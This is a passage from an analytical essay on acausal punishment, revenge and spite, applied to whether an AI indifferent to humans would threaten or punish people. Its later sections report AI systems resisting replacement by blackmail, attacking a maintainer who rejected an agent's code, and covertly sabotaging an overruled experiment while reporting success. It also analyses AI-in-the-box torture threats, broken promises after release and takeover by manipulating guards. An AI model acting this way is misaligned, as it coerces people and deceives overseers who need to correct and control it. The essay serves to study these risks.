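Taylor's dialogue begins with a proposal to punish people who made advanced AI less likely to turn out well. The character who opposes this argues that letting players punish each other makes more bad equilibria possible without adding any good ones.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the argument. Suppose each player may also pay 1 in any round to fine the other 4. Patient players could sustain full cooperation without fines. Fines lower Row's minimax payoff from 1 to −3, because Column can now defect and fine Row. Without fines, Column couldn't make Row cooperate every round while Column always defected, since Row would get 0 and could get 1 by defecting. With fines, Row accepts 0 because the alternative is −3.

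Punishment can still help, though the character goes on to call it useless. Without fines, cooperation required at least a 50% chance of another round. If a defector pays one fine in the next round and both players then return to cooperating, defecting gains 1 and loses 4δ, so the threat is enough when δ is above 1/4. Fines therefore let players who aren't very patient sustain a good outcome that they otherwise couldn't.

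Fines make it easier to enforce whatever the players expect of each other, good or bad. Hanson's cheating game had two equilibria, and agents with harsher punishments or better ways of reading each other may have a great many. The power to punish therefore doesn't by itself make good conduct more likely. How agents behave also depends on what they expect of each other and how they came to expect it.

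### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a possible source for such expectations. He starts from acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate each do something the other values because each predicts that the other will do the same. In the usual example, a civilization that cares about animals and another that cares about paperclips simulate each other and reach a deal. Critch thinks this picture focuses too much on single partners. An agent would do better to work out what a great many others would reward or tolerate, since one act could then satisfy all of them. Agents could also agree on norms and refuse some kinds of trade altogether. He calls this way of thinking "acausal normalcy" and regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt at it.

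If Critch is right, a lone blackmailer has less influence than two-player examples suggest. The countess had only the baron to consider, but an agent that takes thousands of others into account has little reason to adapt its policy to one of them, especially if the rest disapprove of giving in.

Agents that reason about each other's reasoning seem to face an endless regress, but Critch points out that a proof can avoid it. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. Suppose everyone will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true.

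1. If there were a proof of x, there would also be a proof that "if x is provable, x is true", because x alone guarantees it.
2. By the supposition, everyone would then keep the norm. So a proof of x would be enough to make x true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have just proved what the supposition asked for, so everyone keeps the norm.

This result, called Payor's lemma, lets agents coordinate without simulating each other, but it works equally well for any norm. If x is "everyone sets the dial to 99" and the prisoners are disposed to act on the same kind of proof, their reasoning will lead them all to set the dial to 99.

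Critch therefore needs a separate argument that the norms would be decent. He expects many to involve respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilization's planet. Skins, fences and national borders are easy for anyone to notice, so agents reasoning separately are likely to consider the same ones, and he believes most would welcome a norm of respecting them. That seems plausible among rough equals, but a norm that lets the strong cross the boundaries of the weak concerns the same boundaries and is just as easy to think of.

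Wei Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms at all, when each could work out its own values and merge them with everyone else's into one shared set of goals. He added that many of the participants might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident with the wrong goals. Critch answered that merging also needs rules, such as how much weight each party gets and what to do about someone who has deliberately exaggerated their preferences. He doesn't claim that the norms would enforce themselves, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

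### Agents with nothing to fear

One reader of Critch's proposal argued that a powerless agent will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, but an agent that knows nobody can match it probably has no interest in cooperating.

The folk theorem supports this worry. An equilibrium must give each player at least its minimax payoff. If a powerful agent can take most of what it wants whatever the others do, its minimax payoff is high and no threat can make it accept less. A weak agent's minimax payoff may be extremely low, so almost any treatment of it is compatible with equilibrium.

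Uncertainty about whether stronger agents exist could restrain the powerful agent. Suppose it would gain 5 by seizing what a weaker neighbour has, but stronger agents spare only those who spared the weak, and it would lose 100 if they didn't spare it. It should leave its neighbour alone as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that such an agent exists and can tell how it behaves. The critic mentions this kind of uncertainty, along with agents who punish violations on principle even at a loss to themselves, but doubts that the two would fully make up for differences in power. An agent that came to believe it was the strongest anywhere would no longer be restrained by the uncertainty.

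A norm could also apply only to those who have something to offer. Another reader raised the idea that agents would agree never to deliberately bring about what another most wants to avoid, but the agreement as described protects only the agents they are coordinating with. A third asked why an alien civilization would need humanity's consent to visit Earth, since humans currently have so little to offer in return.

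## How does this punishment differ from revenge and spite?

An agent that punishes acausally uses harm to influence what others do. An agent can also value harm for its own sake. It may want retribution, which means harming those it thinks have wronged it, or it may feel general spite and want to harm others whatever they have done. Harm can also be a side effect of something else an agent wants. For example, aliens that ignored humanity's wishes could do people enormous harm without wanting to hurt anyone.

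Yudkowsky's usual example of harm as a side effect is the harm done by an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", because people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition covers retribution, general spite and hatred of a particular group. It excludes an agent that punishes wrongdoing only as a means to something else, so B isn't spiteful when it punishes A in Hanson's cheating game.

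Psychologists can compare these motives using a "welfare tradeoff ratio", the weight someone gives to another's welfare relative to their own (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013, *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*). To gain 1, someone with a ratio of one half would make the other person lose up to 2. At zero, they would inflict any loss for the smallest gain, and below zero they would accept a loss themselves to harm the other person. The paperclip-making AI has a ratio of zero towards people, and a spiteful agent's ratio is negative.

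B can punish A with a ratio of zero, because A's welfare had no weight in B's calculation. B can even punish an A it cares about. Suppose B cares about A's welfare a fifth as much as its own. A's gain of 5 then reduces the harm to B of being cheated from 10 to 9, and A's loss of 10 raises the harm to B of punishing from 3 to 5. The break-even reading accuracy rises only from 0.57 to 0.61.

### Intended harm without malice

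One test of whether an agent intends a harm is whether its plan would still work without the harm. The paperclip-making AI would do just as well if people somehow survived having their atoms taken, so it doesn't intend their deaths. But B's policy deters A from cheating only because the punishment would hurt A, so B intends the harm even if it bears A no ill will.

This punishment is an unusual means because B punishes A after A has already cheated. The philosopher Gary Drescher argues that an act can serve a goal without causing it. According to *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong essay that builds on his book *Good and Real*, Drescher calls this relation a "subjunctive acausal means-end link". A defender of CDT who rejects such links would say that B hurts A for nothing, which would make B foolish but not malicious.

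An AI that kills people for their atoms has no reason to make them suffer or to keep them alive longer than it needs to. A punisher chooses a penalty because the target wants to avoid it, and if two penalties take the same resources to carry out, it may choose the one the target fears more. But the target can escape punishment by not cheating, whereas behaving well doesn't give an AI less reason to take someone's atoms.

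An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. This wouldn't be acausal punishment, because it would work just as well if nobody had predicted it.

### When the punisher enjoys it

Suppose B places value v on each unit of harm it does to A. Punishing A does 10 units of harm to A and 3 to B, so B's net gain is 10v − 3. If v is above 0.3, B will punish A even under CDT, whether or not A predicted anything.

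If B wants retribution, it punishes A only for cheating, so an A that can tell this will leave B alone. General spite doesn't deter A, because a generally spiteful B with v above 0.3 hurts A whatever A does. A then ends up at −5 if it cheats and −10 if it holds back, so it does better by cheating.

McCullough and colleagues report some evidence of this from laboratory studies in which pairs of people negotiated for 250 rounds. Pairs who more often answered punishment with punishment also rewarded each other more often, while pairs who more often punished regardless of what the other had just done rewarded each other less. These are correlations, and people in hostile pairs may simply have been more inclined to lash out.

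A very strong taste for retribution gives B a reason to provoke A into cheating. B gets more from being cheated and taking revenge (10v − 13) than from being left alone if v is above 1.3. If B punishes only to influence A, it never wants A to cheat, because it ends up 13 worse off even when it punishes A successfully.

### Telling the motives apart

The motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. The table shows when an agent with each motive would accept a loss to hurt its target, assuming that any taste for harm outweighs the cost.

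| Circumstances | Ordinary deterrence | Acausal punishment | Retribution | General spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target did nothing the agent objects to | No | No | No | Yes |
| The target offended, but nobody will ever learn of the punishment | No | Yes, if the target could predict it | Yes | Yes |
| The target offended, but couldn't have predicted the agent's response | Only if others will hear of it | No | Yes | Yes |
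| A cheaper fake would influence the same people equally well | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would pay to punish someone who would never find out. In the game, two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee, who received between two and six times that amount and could return none, a quarter or half of it. One of the two players then had another 5 francs to spend on punishment, and every franc spent took 2 from the trustee. In some games, the trustee would get a letter about any punishment. In others, he would never find out, and his final payment wouldn't reveal it. Sometimes a computer decided how much the trustee returned.

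In an experiment by Crockett and colleagues, 111 men punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning half, even when the trustee would never learn of the punishment. They punished less when a computer had made the trustee's choice, so general spite can't explain all of the hidden punishment. They also punished more when the trustee would find out about it. Crockett and colleagues conclude that people will pay for pure retribution, since a punishment that nobody learns about can't deter anyone.

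That conclusion assumes that deterrence works only through what people learn afterwards. An acausal punisher would also punish in secret if the trustee could have predicted it. The experiment didn't vary what trustees could predict before they decided, so it can't distinguish acausal punishment from retribution. Retribution is still the more likely explanation, because anonymous strangers have little information for predicting each other's behavior.

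The punishers' stated motives didn't help much in explaining their behavior. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average and retribution only 1.75, but those who admitted to retributive motives were no more likely to spend money on hidden retribution than those who didn't.

Severity can also help distinguish this punishment from revenge and spite. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham justifies punishment by the crime it prevents, and calls any suffering beyond what deterrence requires "misery run to waste". But he counts the offender's suffering as a loss because the offender is also a member of the community, whereas a punisher indifferent to that suffering would count only its own losses.

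Suppose A reads B with 90% accuracy. A penalty of about 5.6 is then enough to make A expect a loss from cheating B when it reads B as a punisher. If B loses more by imposing harsher penalties, it has a reason to reduce the penalty from 10 to about 5.6. But if B would also lose only 3 by imposing a penalty of 1,000, it has no reason to be gentler, and might choose the larger penalty in case A reads it poorly. So an instrumental punisher gives up no more than it needs to, but this doesn't limit how much the target suffers.

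Retribution can be milder than deterrence. If B could catch only one cheater in ten, it would need a penalty of more than 50 to outweigh a gain of 5, while a B that wanted only to give A what it deserved might be satisfied with 10. What raises or lowers the penalty is a better sign of the motive than its size. A 2019 review of research on revenge, as quoted by Macé and colleagues, reports that people choosing a punishment pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another.

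Bentham also wrote that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging him in person, it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang the man himself. A vengeful person wouldn't be satisfied with the effigy. An acausal punisher would be, unless the target could tell beforehand that the punishment would be staged. In that case the punisher might have to carry out a real one without having any taste for it. (Whether an AI could fake its punishments matters again when the targets lived before it existed.)

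For the same reason, instrumental threats are easier to make safe. A baron who wants only money would accept the worthless token as a substitute for exposure if it worked equally well, but a spiteful baron would still want to see the countess ruined. Macé and colleagues argue that spite can make an agent more willing to fight than to settle, because the agent gets more out of winning and minds the harm from a conflict less when the other side also suffers.

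### Choosing to become vengeful

Punishment is harder to distinguish from revenge if an agent gives itself a desire for revenge so that others will believe its threats. A CDT agent in B's position could do this by raising v slightly above 0.3 for cheaters. It would then want to punish A if A cheated, much as Kavka's leader would retaliate after corrupting herself.

Macé and colleagues call this use of spite a "commitment device". Economists have modelled how such tastes could evolve when agents act rationally on their preferences and selection favours the preferences that bring the best results. In these models, selection doesn't favour kind or spiteful concern for how others fare if nobody can observe it. So a taste for revenge, like a policy of punishing, helps B only if others can detect it.

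By the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, a B that has changed itself in this way is spiteful, because the definition depends on what an agent wants, not how it came to want it. B may now punish in secret, punish people who couldn't have read it, and refuse to replace real punishment with a convincing fake. B acquired its taste for punishment in order to influence A, but the taste can persist when punishing can no longer influence anyone. Macé and colleagues focus on spite partly because they expect an AI's preferences to last longer than its other features, since agents generally try to preserve their preferences.

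A careful B could limit its taste for punishing to cheaters who could have predicted it, and make itself equally happy with a fake punishment. It would then treat cheaters exactly as a UDT agent would. The only difference would be that the vengeful B would count punishing as a small gain, while the UDT agent would count it as a loss of 3.

A UDT agent that others can read doesn't need a taste for revenge, because its policy already deters them. It might still want one if others found anger easier to recognize than a policy, as people probably do. Macé and colleagues say developers might in principle want AIs to have updateless punishment policies without any desire for harm itself, but that this could be difficult in practice.

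### Revenge as evolved deterrence

Philosophers and psychologists have often defined revenge as making people suffer because they made you suffer, with no further aim. McCullough and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't explain why people want revenge. They think the desire evolved because it led others to treat avengers with more care. Someone who suffers for harming an avenger learns not to do it again, and others who hear about it learn not to try. An avenger doesn't have to think about deterrence, just as people can crave sugar without thinking about how calories helped their ancestors survive.

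There is reasonable evidence that the prospect of retaliation changes behaviour. People offer about 40% of the money in the ultimatum game, but only about 28% in a version where the other person can't reject the offer. In a 1977 experiment, a reviewer harshly criticized essays by male students, who returned the next day to give him what they believed were electric shocks. The students gave weaker shocks if they expected to swap places with him afterwards.

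Avengers also seem to care about their reputations. One study found that an argument between two men in the street was twice as likely to turn violent if a third person was there, although some laboratory studies have found that observers make no difference. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that when people don't know how a wrongdoer would treat them, they infer it from how he mistreats others, and this inference predicts whether they punish him. When they do know how he treats them, that drives punishment instead. This fits the idea that people punish to protect themselves in future dealings, which is ordinary deterrence.

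The 2019 review, however, found little sign that people take revenge with deterrence in mind. People take revenge even when they know they won't meet the other person again. McCullough and colleagues suggest that one-off encounters were probably rarer among people's ancestors, so a desire for revenge that usually protected them now also makes drivers rage at strangers they will never see again. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since useful and useless revenge can both count as products of the same system.

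*‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, applies this account to Kavka's subject, nuclear deterrence. It argues that threats of retaliation are credible, even though retaliating would gain nothing, because everyone knows people want revenge however much it harms them. A leader who weighed the benefits first would be less frightening. The article suggests this is partly why countries station small numbers of troops on an ally's territory. The troops may be too few to repel an invasion, but their deaths would make their country want to fight.

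The article distinguishes revenge from retaliation that is roughly proportionate to the harm and aims to change the other side's behaviour. Revenge comes from hatred, tends to be out of proportion, and is satisfied only when the enemy suffers. Leaders without this hatred can imitate its effects by making retaliation automatic and irreversible, provided the enemy knows they have done so.

The argument provides weaker evidence that vengefulness has actually kept the peace. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was too angry to control, but by the article's own account this didn't appear to work. The article also relies on brain studies to show that people find the prospect of revenge rewarding. Crockett and colleagues warn that the brain regions involved also respond to distant benefits, such as better behaviour in future, and sometimes to unpleasant outcomes.

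### Vengeance as an approximate policy

Some LessWrong users have suggested that these feelings lead people to act as a timeless decision theory would recommend. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* compares natural selection to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In both cases, only minds with the right disposition survive. People may therefore have inherited a tendency to do things that can no longer benefit them, which they experience as a feeling that they ought to do them. Drescher suggests that people who don't recognize the acausal link behind such a feeling believe instead that someone simply deserves to be treated well or, in the case of retribution, badly.

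*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a LessWrong essay from 2011, likewise describes moral rules as built-in substitutes for reasoning that evolution hadn't yet made reliable. Its example is a surgeon who could secretly kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save five patients. A CDT surgeon who cared about everyone equally might do it, but a TDT surgeon wouldn't. If surgeons like her were willing to kill people for their organs, people could work that out and would stay away from hospitals.

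One reader of the essay wondered whether ideas of honour and just vengeance had evolved as approximations to TDT, by making people the sort who would keep faith with others and punish those who could predict them. The reader pointed out that Captain Ahab seems madder than the Count of Monte Cristo because he wants revenge on a whale, which can't model him the way a person could. The comparison illustrates the idea, but both men are fictional, and Ahab also seems mad because the whale isn't morally responsible for what it did.

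A critic of the earlier essay thought evolution had left people with ordinary decision theory and changed their preferences instead. On this view, the hitchhiker pays because he hates breaking promises, and the driver trusts him because people are bad at hiding a lie. A similar dislike of letting wrongs go unpunished would explain revenge. Behaviour alone may not settle the question, since a CDT agent with v above 0.3 and a UDT agent with no taste for revenge would both punish A. Another reader objected that someone who only looked as if they would pay would do better than someone who paid, so evolution should produce an arms race between deception and detection.

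The comparison with the driver is also imperfect because the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do, while natural selection doesn't predict anything. A taste for revenge could have spread just because people who had suffered or seen it behaved better afterwards, even if nobody could tell in advance who was vengeful. So the evidence that revenge evolved as a deterrent doesn't show that acausal punishment ever benefited anyone. It could have done so only if people recognized an avenger's character before deciding whether to wrong him. That is plausible in small groups, but most of this research doesn't test it.

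An AI wouldn't inherit a taste for revenge from human ancestors, though it might acquire one in training. Without that taste, it would have a motive to punish people only if punishing them, or having a policy of doing so, got it something else it wanted.

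## Would an AI that does not care about humans have reason to punish them?

An AI with no taste for revenge could still find itself in B's position in the cheating game. Suppose it exists alongside people who can help or hinder it, and its terminal goals give no weight to how humans fare. The case for its having a reason to punish them needs five premises:

1. What humans do affects how well the AI achieves its goal.
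2. Humans can predict, better than by guessing, whether the AI would punish them for getting in its way.
3. Enough of them would give way if they expected punishment.
4. The AI gains more from their giving way than it loses by punishing those who don't.
5. It has no cheaper way to get the same result.

If all five hold, punishing is the AI's best policy, and a UDT agent would carry it out even when a particular punishment could no longer achieve anything. (Whether an AI would reason by UDT is a separate question, and so is whether its motive could extend to people who acted before it existed.)

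### Why the goal hardly matters

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and people are deciding whether to close one of its factories. Closing it would mean 10 million fewer paperclips, and punishing the people would use enough steel and energy to make another 3 million. These losses are the same as B's in the cheating game, except that they are measured in millions of paperclips, so the break-even reading accuracy is again about 0.57. The break-even accuracy would be the same if the AI wanted postage stamps or proofs of theorems.

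Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, points out that a paperclip maximiser following these theories cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when that gets it more paperclips, even though people sometimes expect such agents to be friendly to one another. If it punished people, it would also do so to get more paperclips.

The argument doesn't apply to every goal. An AI that wants only to finish a calculation within the next second gives people no time to interfere, and one that wants only to obey its operators would defeat its own goal by coercing them. Punishing people is also worse for an AI that cares about them, as it was for a B that cared about A. For an indifferent AI, the only downsides are the resources it uses and whatever people do to it in return.

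### Threats that need no acausal motive

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't do much to achieve the goal afterwards. It might therefore threaten the person about to switch it off. Such a threat is ordinary causal influence, since the person hears it and may act differently as a result.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study, put 16 models from several AI companies in this situation. Each model played an AI called Alex that handled email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. In the main blackmail test, its instructions gave it the harmless goal of serving American interests, a goal its replacement would not share. The researchers implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody above him could be reached,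 and that his successors would agree with him. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80%, and Qwen3-235B 9%.

The researchers had made premise 5 true by removing the alternatives. Anthropic found that models preferred ethical means when they had them, and The Next Web (2026) notes that the 96% figure is not a real-world rate. But the study shows that a model can resort to threats even when no one has given it a hostile goal.

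The acausal motive would matter if Kyle ignored the threat. Suppose the wipe is seconds away and nothing can stop it. Exposing the affair would do nothing for Alex's goal, so a CDT agent wouldn't do it, but a UDT agent whose behavior Kyle could predict would expose him anyway. Anthropic's percentages count attempts at blackmail, so they don't show whether any model would carry out its threat once doing so could no longer help it.

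The models may not have been reasoning strategically. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly attribute the behavior to gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted largely of conversations and didn't cover acting with tools. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in that story to act. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An agent that was calculating the best policy should have ignored the name, because it doesn't affect the payoffs.

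In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic as saying that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail people in these tests. These results support the explanation that models learned to blackmail from stories, although the training could also have changed the models' goals.

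At least one case has occurred outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Lynch and colleagues interpret the attack as an attempt to make him reverse his decision, which would be ordinary pressure. It would have been acausal punishment if he could no longer change his decision and the agent had attacked him anyway, because he might have foreseen the attack before deciding.

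### Can people read an AI's policy?

The second premise is probably the weakest. Most of the relevant discussion is about whether an AI would keep its promises, but it also bears on threats, because both depend on someone predicting what the AI will do later.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a young AI that is indifferent to humans and that people could still shut down. They agree to let it become a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. The supplement predicts that the AI would break the agreement, for two reasons.

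An AI that does not care about humans would lack anything like human honour. People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, probably because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an accurate sense of when their reputation was at stake. AI training works differently and would be unlikely to produce the same dislike. The AI would also have nothing to gain by keeping its word once it was in control. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist, and the supplement says those powers saw themselves as being in the last round of the game.

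A UDT agent might still keep the promise if people had released it only because they could tell it would. Soares doubts that people could tell this. He imagines people who don't fully understand an AI but think there is a 50% chance that it will give them half the universe. They release it because a quarter of the universe, on average, is better than what they expect from the next AI. But they would have released a treacherous AI on the same grounds, and it would have ended up with twice as many paperclips as an AI that kept its promise.

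Let k be the probability that people release an AI that would keep its promise, and b the probability that they release one that is otherwise the same but would break it. If the AI has promised a fraction f of its resources, keeping the promise is the better policy when

k(1 − f) > b.

If an AI promises people half the universe for releasing it, keeping the promise is better for the AI only if people are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. If people can't tell the two apart, they are equally likely to release either, and breaking the promise is better for the AI, however small the promised share.

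The supplement compares these people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase seems worthwhile if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But a clever dealer who sees that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one will bring out a broken one. Similarly, an AI might keep agreements with those who can recognize an honest partner and break them with everyone else.

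Agents that understand each other well enough don't have this problem. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might reach agreements in a similar way. People, however, would have to work out how a young AI will make decisions after it has become far more intelligent, which is harder than finding out what it intends now. The young AI might itself be wrong about how it will decide later.

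### A very small promise

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Soares devoted much of his argument to half the universe, when the more important question was whether an AI would spend a tiny fraction of its resources on people. He suggested a fraction between a millionth and a trillionth, which would still do a great deal for everyone now alive. If f is a millionth, k has to exceed b by only about one part in a million, and people might manage that with very little insight into the AI. Greenblatt added that even an AI willing to spend this much might kill huge numbers of people in a conflict with them, or in a rush to stay ahead of rival AIs.

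Soares considered an AI that gives people a single star system, which he put at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He thought a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse even that, by studying the people who released it and finding that they had been looking at the wrong part of its code. He estimated that this would take about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide (10⁻²⁴ corresponds to about 80). A UDT agent could act on such evidence, because its policy can be to keep promises only to people who it later finds were able to read its code.

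Soares offered this as a guess, and it requires the AI to be very certain. The AI would have to rule out every way people might have picked up some hint of its character. But Greenblatt's objection shows only that a little such insight might be enough, not that people have any.

Other parties could also give the AI a reason to be kind. Soares allowed that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from it, and a reader suggested that surviving humans in other branches of a quantum universe might reward it for sparing people. Soares replied that this would be charity from someone else, not a bargain between the AI and the people it had defeated. Either incentive would also give the AI a reason not to punish people, if whoever offered it cared how the AI treated them.

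### Would the same AI carry out its threats?

If people can't distinguish an AI that would punish them from one that is bluffing, they behave the same way towards both. Reading accuracy is then 0.5, and punishing people after they have interfered wastes resources. So anyone who expects an AI to break its promises because people can't read it should also expect it not to carry out acausal threats, for the same reason.

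The two cases can still differ because the AI may have to give up far more in one than in the other. Giving up half the universe is a huge loss, while a very powerful AI could punish one person using almost no resources. Suppose the AI loses a millionth as much by punishing someone as it lost through their interference. By the formula from the cheating game, the break-even accuracy is then about 50.000025%. Greenblatt's point about acts of kindness that take very few resources therefore applies to acts of cruelty too.

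That tiny advantage depends on how people respond. Someone who suspects that an AI is a punisher may leave it alone, but may also try harder to shut it down. If the second reaction is even slightly more common, the AI does better as an agent that doesn't punish. It isn't obvious which reaction would be more common among people who can barely tell whether the AI is a punisher.

A threat is also easier to specify than a bargain. Soares points out that people would have to explain what they wanted from a bargain in terms that an alien mind couldn't misinterpret, and that "do what's good" would not be enough. An AI making a threat doesn't need as precise an understanding of human values, because many things hurt people.

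Better methods for reading AIs would make their threats more credible, as well as their promises. But people who could read an AI that well wouldn't have to release one that threatened them. Soares similarly says that anyone who could verify that an AI would keep a bargain could probably build one that did good things without a bargain.

None of this applies to an AI that still has to deal with people. It may keep small promises and carry out small threats for the sake of its reputation, as a CDT agent would.

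### The AI in the box

The third premise is that enough people would give in to the threat. Some people's decisions may hardly depend on what an AI would do. Soares expects that a bureaucracy would release a dangerous AI because a competitor was close behind, regardless of how the AI would behave. A threat can't influence people who decide this way. As in the cheating game, a policy of punishing can still be worth having when there are many such people, but only if the rest would give in.

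A thought experiment that Armstrong posted on LessWrong shows how much pressure an AI might apply. An AI runs on a sealed computer and can communicate only through a text terminal. After failing to persuade its guard, Dave, to let it out, it tells him as he is about to leave that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand years of subjective time. It adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and that the torture will begin only if the copy refuses to release it. It asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

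This threat can work on Dave in two ways. If he is the original, he won't be tortured, but he may care what happens to the copies. If he is a copy, he is in danger himself, and he loses nothing by agreeing to release the AI because the original makes the real decision. If Dave thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any of three million copies, he has about a one in three million chance of being the original, so even a selfish CDT agent might give in.

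If the original Dave refuses and goes home, though, the AI has no causal reason to use its computing power for torture. It has an acausal reason only if Dave could tell beforehand whether it would follow through, and his only evidence is words on a screen. Armstrong also asked readers to imagine that Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. That would make the threat much harder to dismiss.

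Dai suggested a version that resembles prepunishment, in which the AI says it has already predicted the original's choice and has tortured or spared the copies accordingly. Switching the AI off would then be too late to help them. Another user replied that it would still prevent the AI from doing the same thing again. If the AI can make copies of people to torture, its guard has a strong reason to switch it off.

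Yudkowsky's answer was to ignore the blackmail, although he said he couldn't yet derive this from his theory. Refusing works best against a threatener that predicts people well, and an AI that can run exact copies of Dave should predict him almost perfectly. If Dave would refuse, his copies refuse too, and the AI learns that the threat won't work before making it to him. This requires that Dave really would refuse, which may be difficult when the AI has just threatened to torture millions of people.

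Dai concluded more broadly that an AI that cares about people is open to threats to torture simulated people, whereas a paperclip maximiser is not. The threatening AI can create these victims on its own computers. Some readers answered that one could threaten a paperclip maximiser with fewer paperclips. But making a paperclip and then melting it leaves the total unchanged, so the threatener would have to destroy paperclips the maximiser already had or stop it from making more.

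Dai compared this to a negotiation where one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds one. Another reader objected that the two sides' losses aren't on a common scale, and that Dai's baseline, where each side ignores the other, isn't special. Both objections seem right, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on a common scale or a special baseline. The number of paperclips can't fall below zero, while the number of suffering people could keep rising as long as the AI had computers to run them on. Caring about people therefore lowers the minimax payoff that others can hold an agent to.

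A larger threatened loss also makes refusal harder to justify. If the countess stood to lose 1,000,000 instead of 100, the baron would have to predict her with an accuracy above 0.99999, rather than 0.91, for refusing to be her better policy. An indifferent AI has little to lose when someone threatens to harm others, but it can use such threats against anyone who cares about them.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

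An AI that wants people to leave its factory alone could pay them. Suppose it promises 1 to anyone who cooperates, and people read its promises with 90% accuracy. It pays out 90% of the time and loses 10 the rest of the time, for an expected loss of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, compared with 1.3 for a policy of punishing. The AI loses less by threatening here because it has to keep a promise whenever the promise works, but has to carry out a threat only when the threat fails.

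However, people who learn that an AI is willing to hurt them have a good reason to attack it first. If the AI counts a shutdown as a loss of 100, the threat loses its advantage once it raises the chance of a shutdown by 0.6 percentage points. The AI could also pay people as soon as they help it, so nobody would need to predict its later behaviour. While people can still shut it down, trade looks much safer than threats.

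An AI might give up even less by persuading or deceiving people. If it could convince them that closing the factory was a bad idea, it would lose nothing. It could also make threats it didn't mean if people couldn't detect a bluff.

Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used deception in a simulated AI laboratory. It had objected to an experiment that would remove certain internal representations from another model, and the project lead had overruled it. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, one did so once and the rest never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary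 use. But the case illustrates a drawback of threats, which reveal the AI's opposition in a way that secret changes don't.

A strong enough AI can also take control. Soares thinks this would happen in most of the bargaining scenarios people imagine, because a superintelligence would find a way to manipulate whoever was guarding it. It would then need neither promises nor threats, so the fifth premise would not hold.

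### As the balance of power shifts

The gain from a policy of punishing can't be larger than the harm that people could otherwise do. Suppose that they read the AI with 90% accuracy throughout, and that its position changes as follows:

| Stage | Loss if people interfere | Cost of punishing them | Average gain from a policy of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can easily shut the AI down | 100 | 1,000 | −20 |
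| Each side can seriously hurt the other | 100 | 30 | 77 |
| The AI is in control | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.079 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be fairly general. At first, the AI may be unable to punish anyone, and if it could, doing so would probably get it shut down. Its motive is strongest when people still have enough power to affect it significantly but not enough to destroy it for retaliating. Once the AI is in control, people can do almost nothing that it would need to deter. If they also could no longer read the AI, even the gain of 0.079 would become a small loss.

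*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes the last stage from the human side, arguing that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may stop working against an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. It says this is partly because such an AI might not weigh consequences and change its behaviour as human adversaries do. That seems doubtful for a paperclip maximiser, which would weigh consequences very carefully. People would fail to deter it because they could no longer do much to reduce the number of paperclips, so it would also have little need to deter them.

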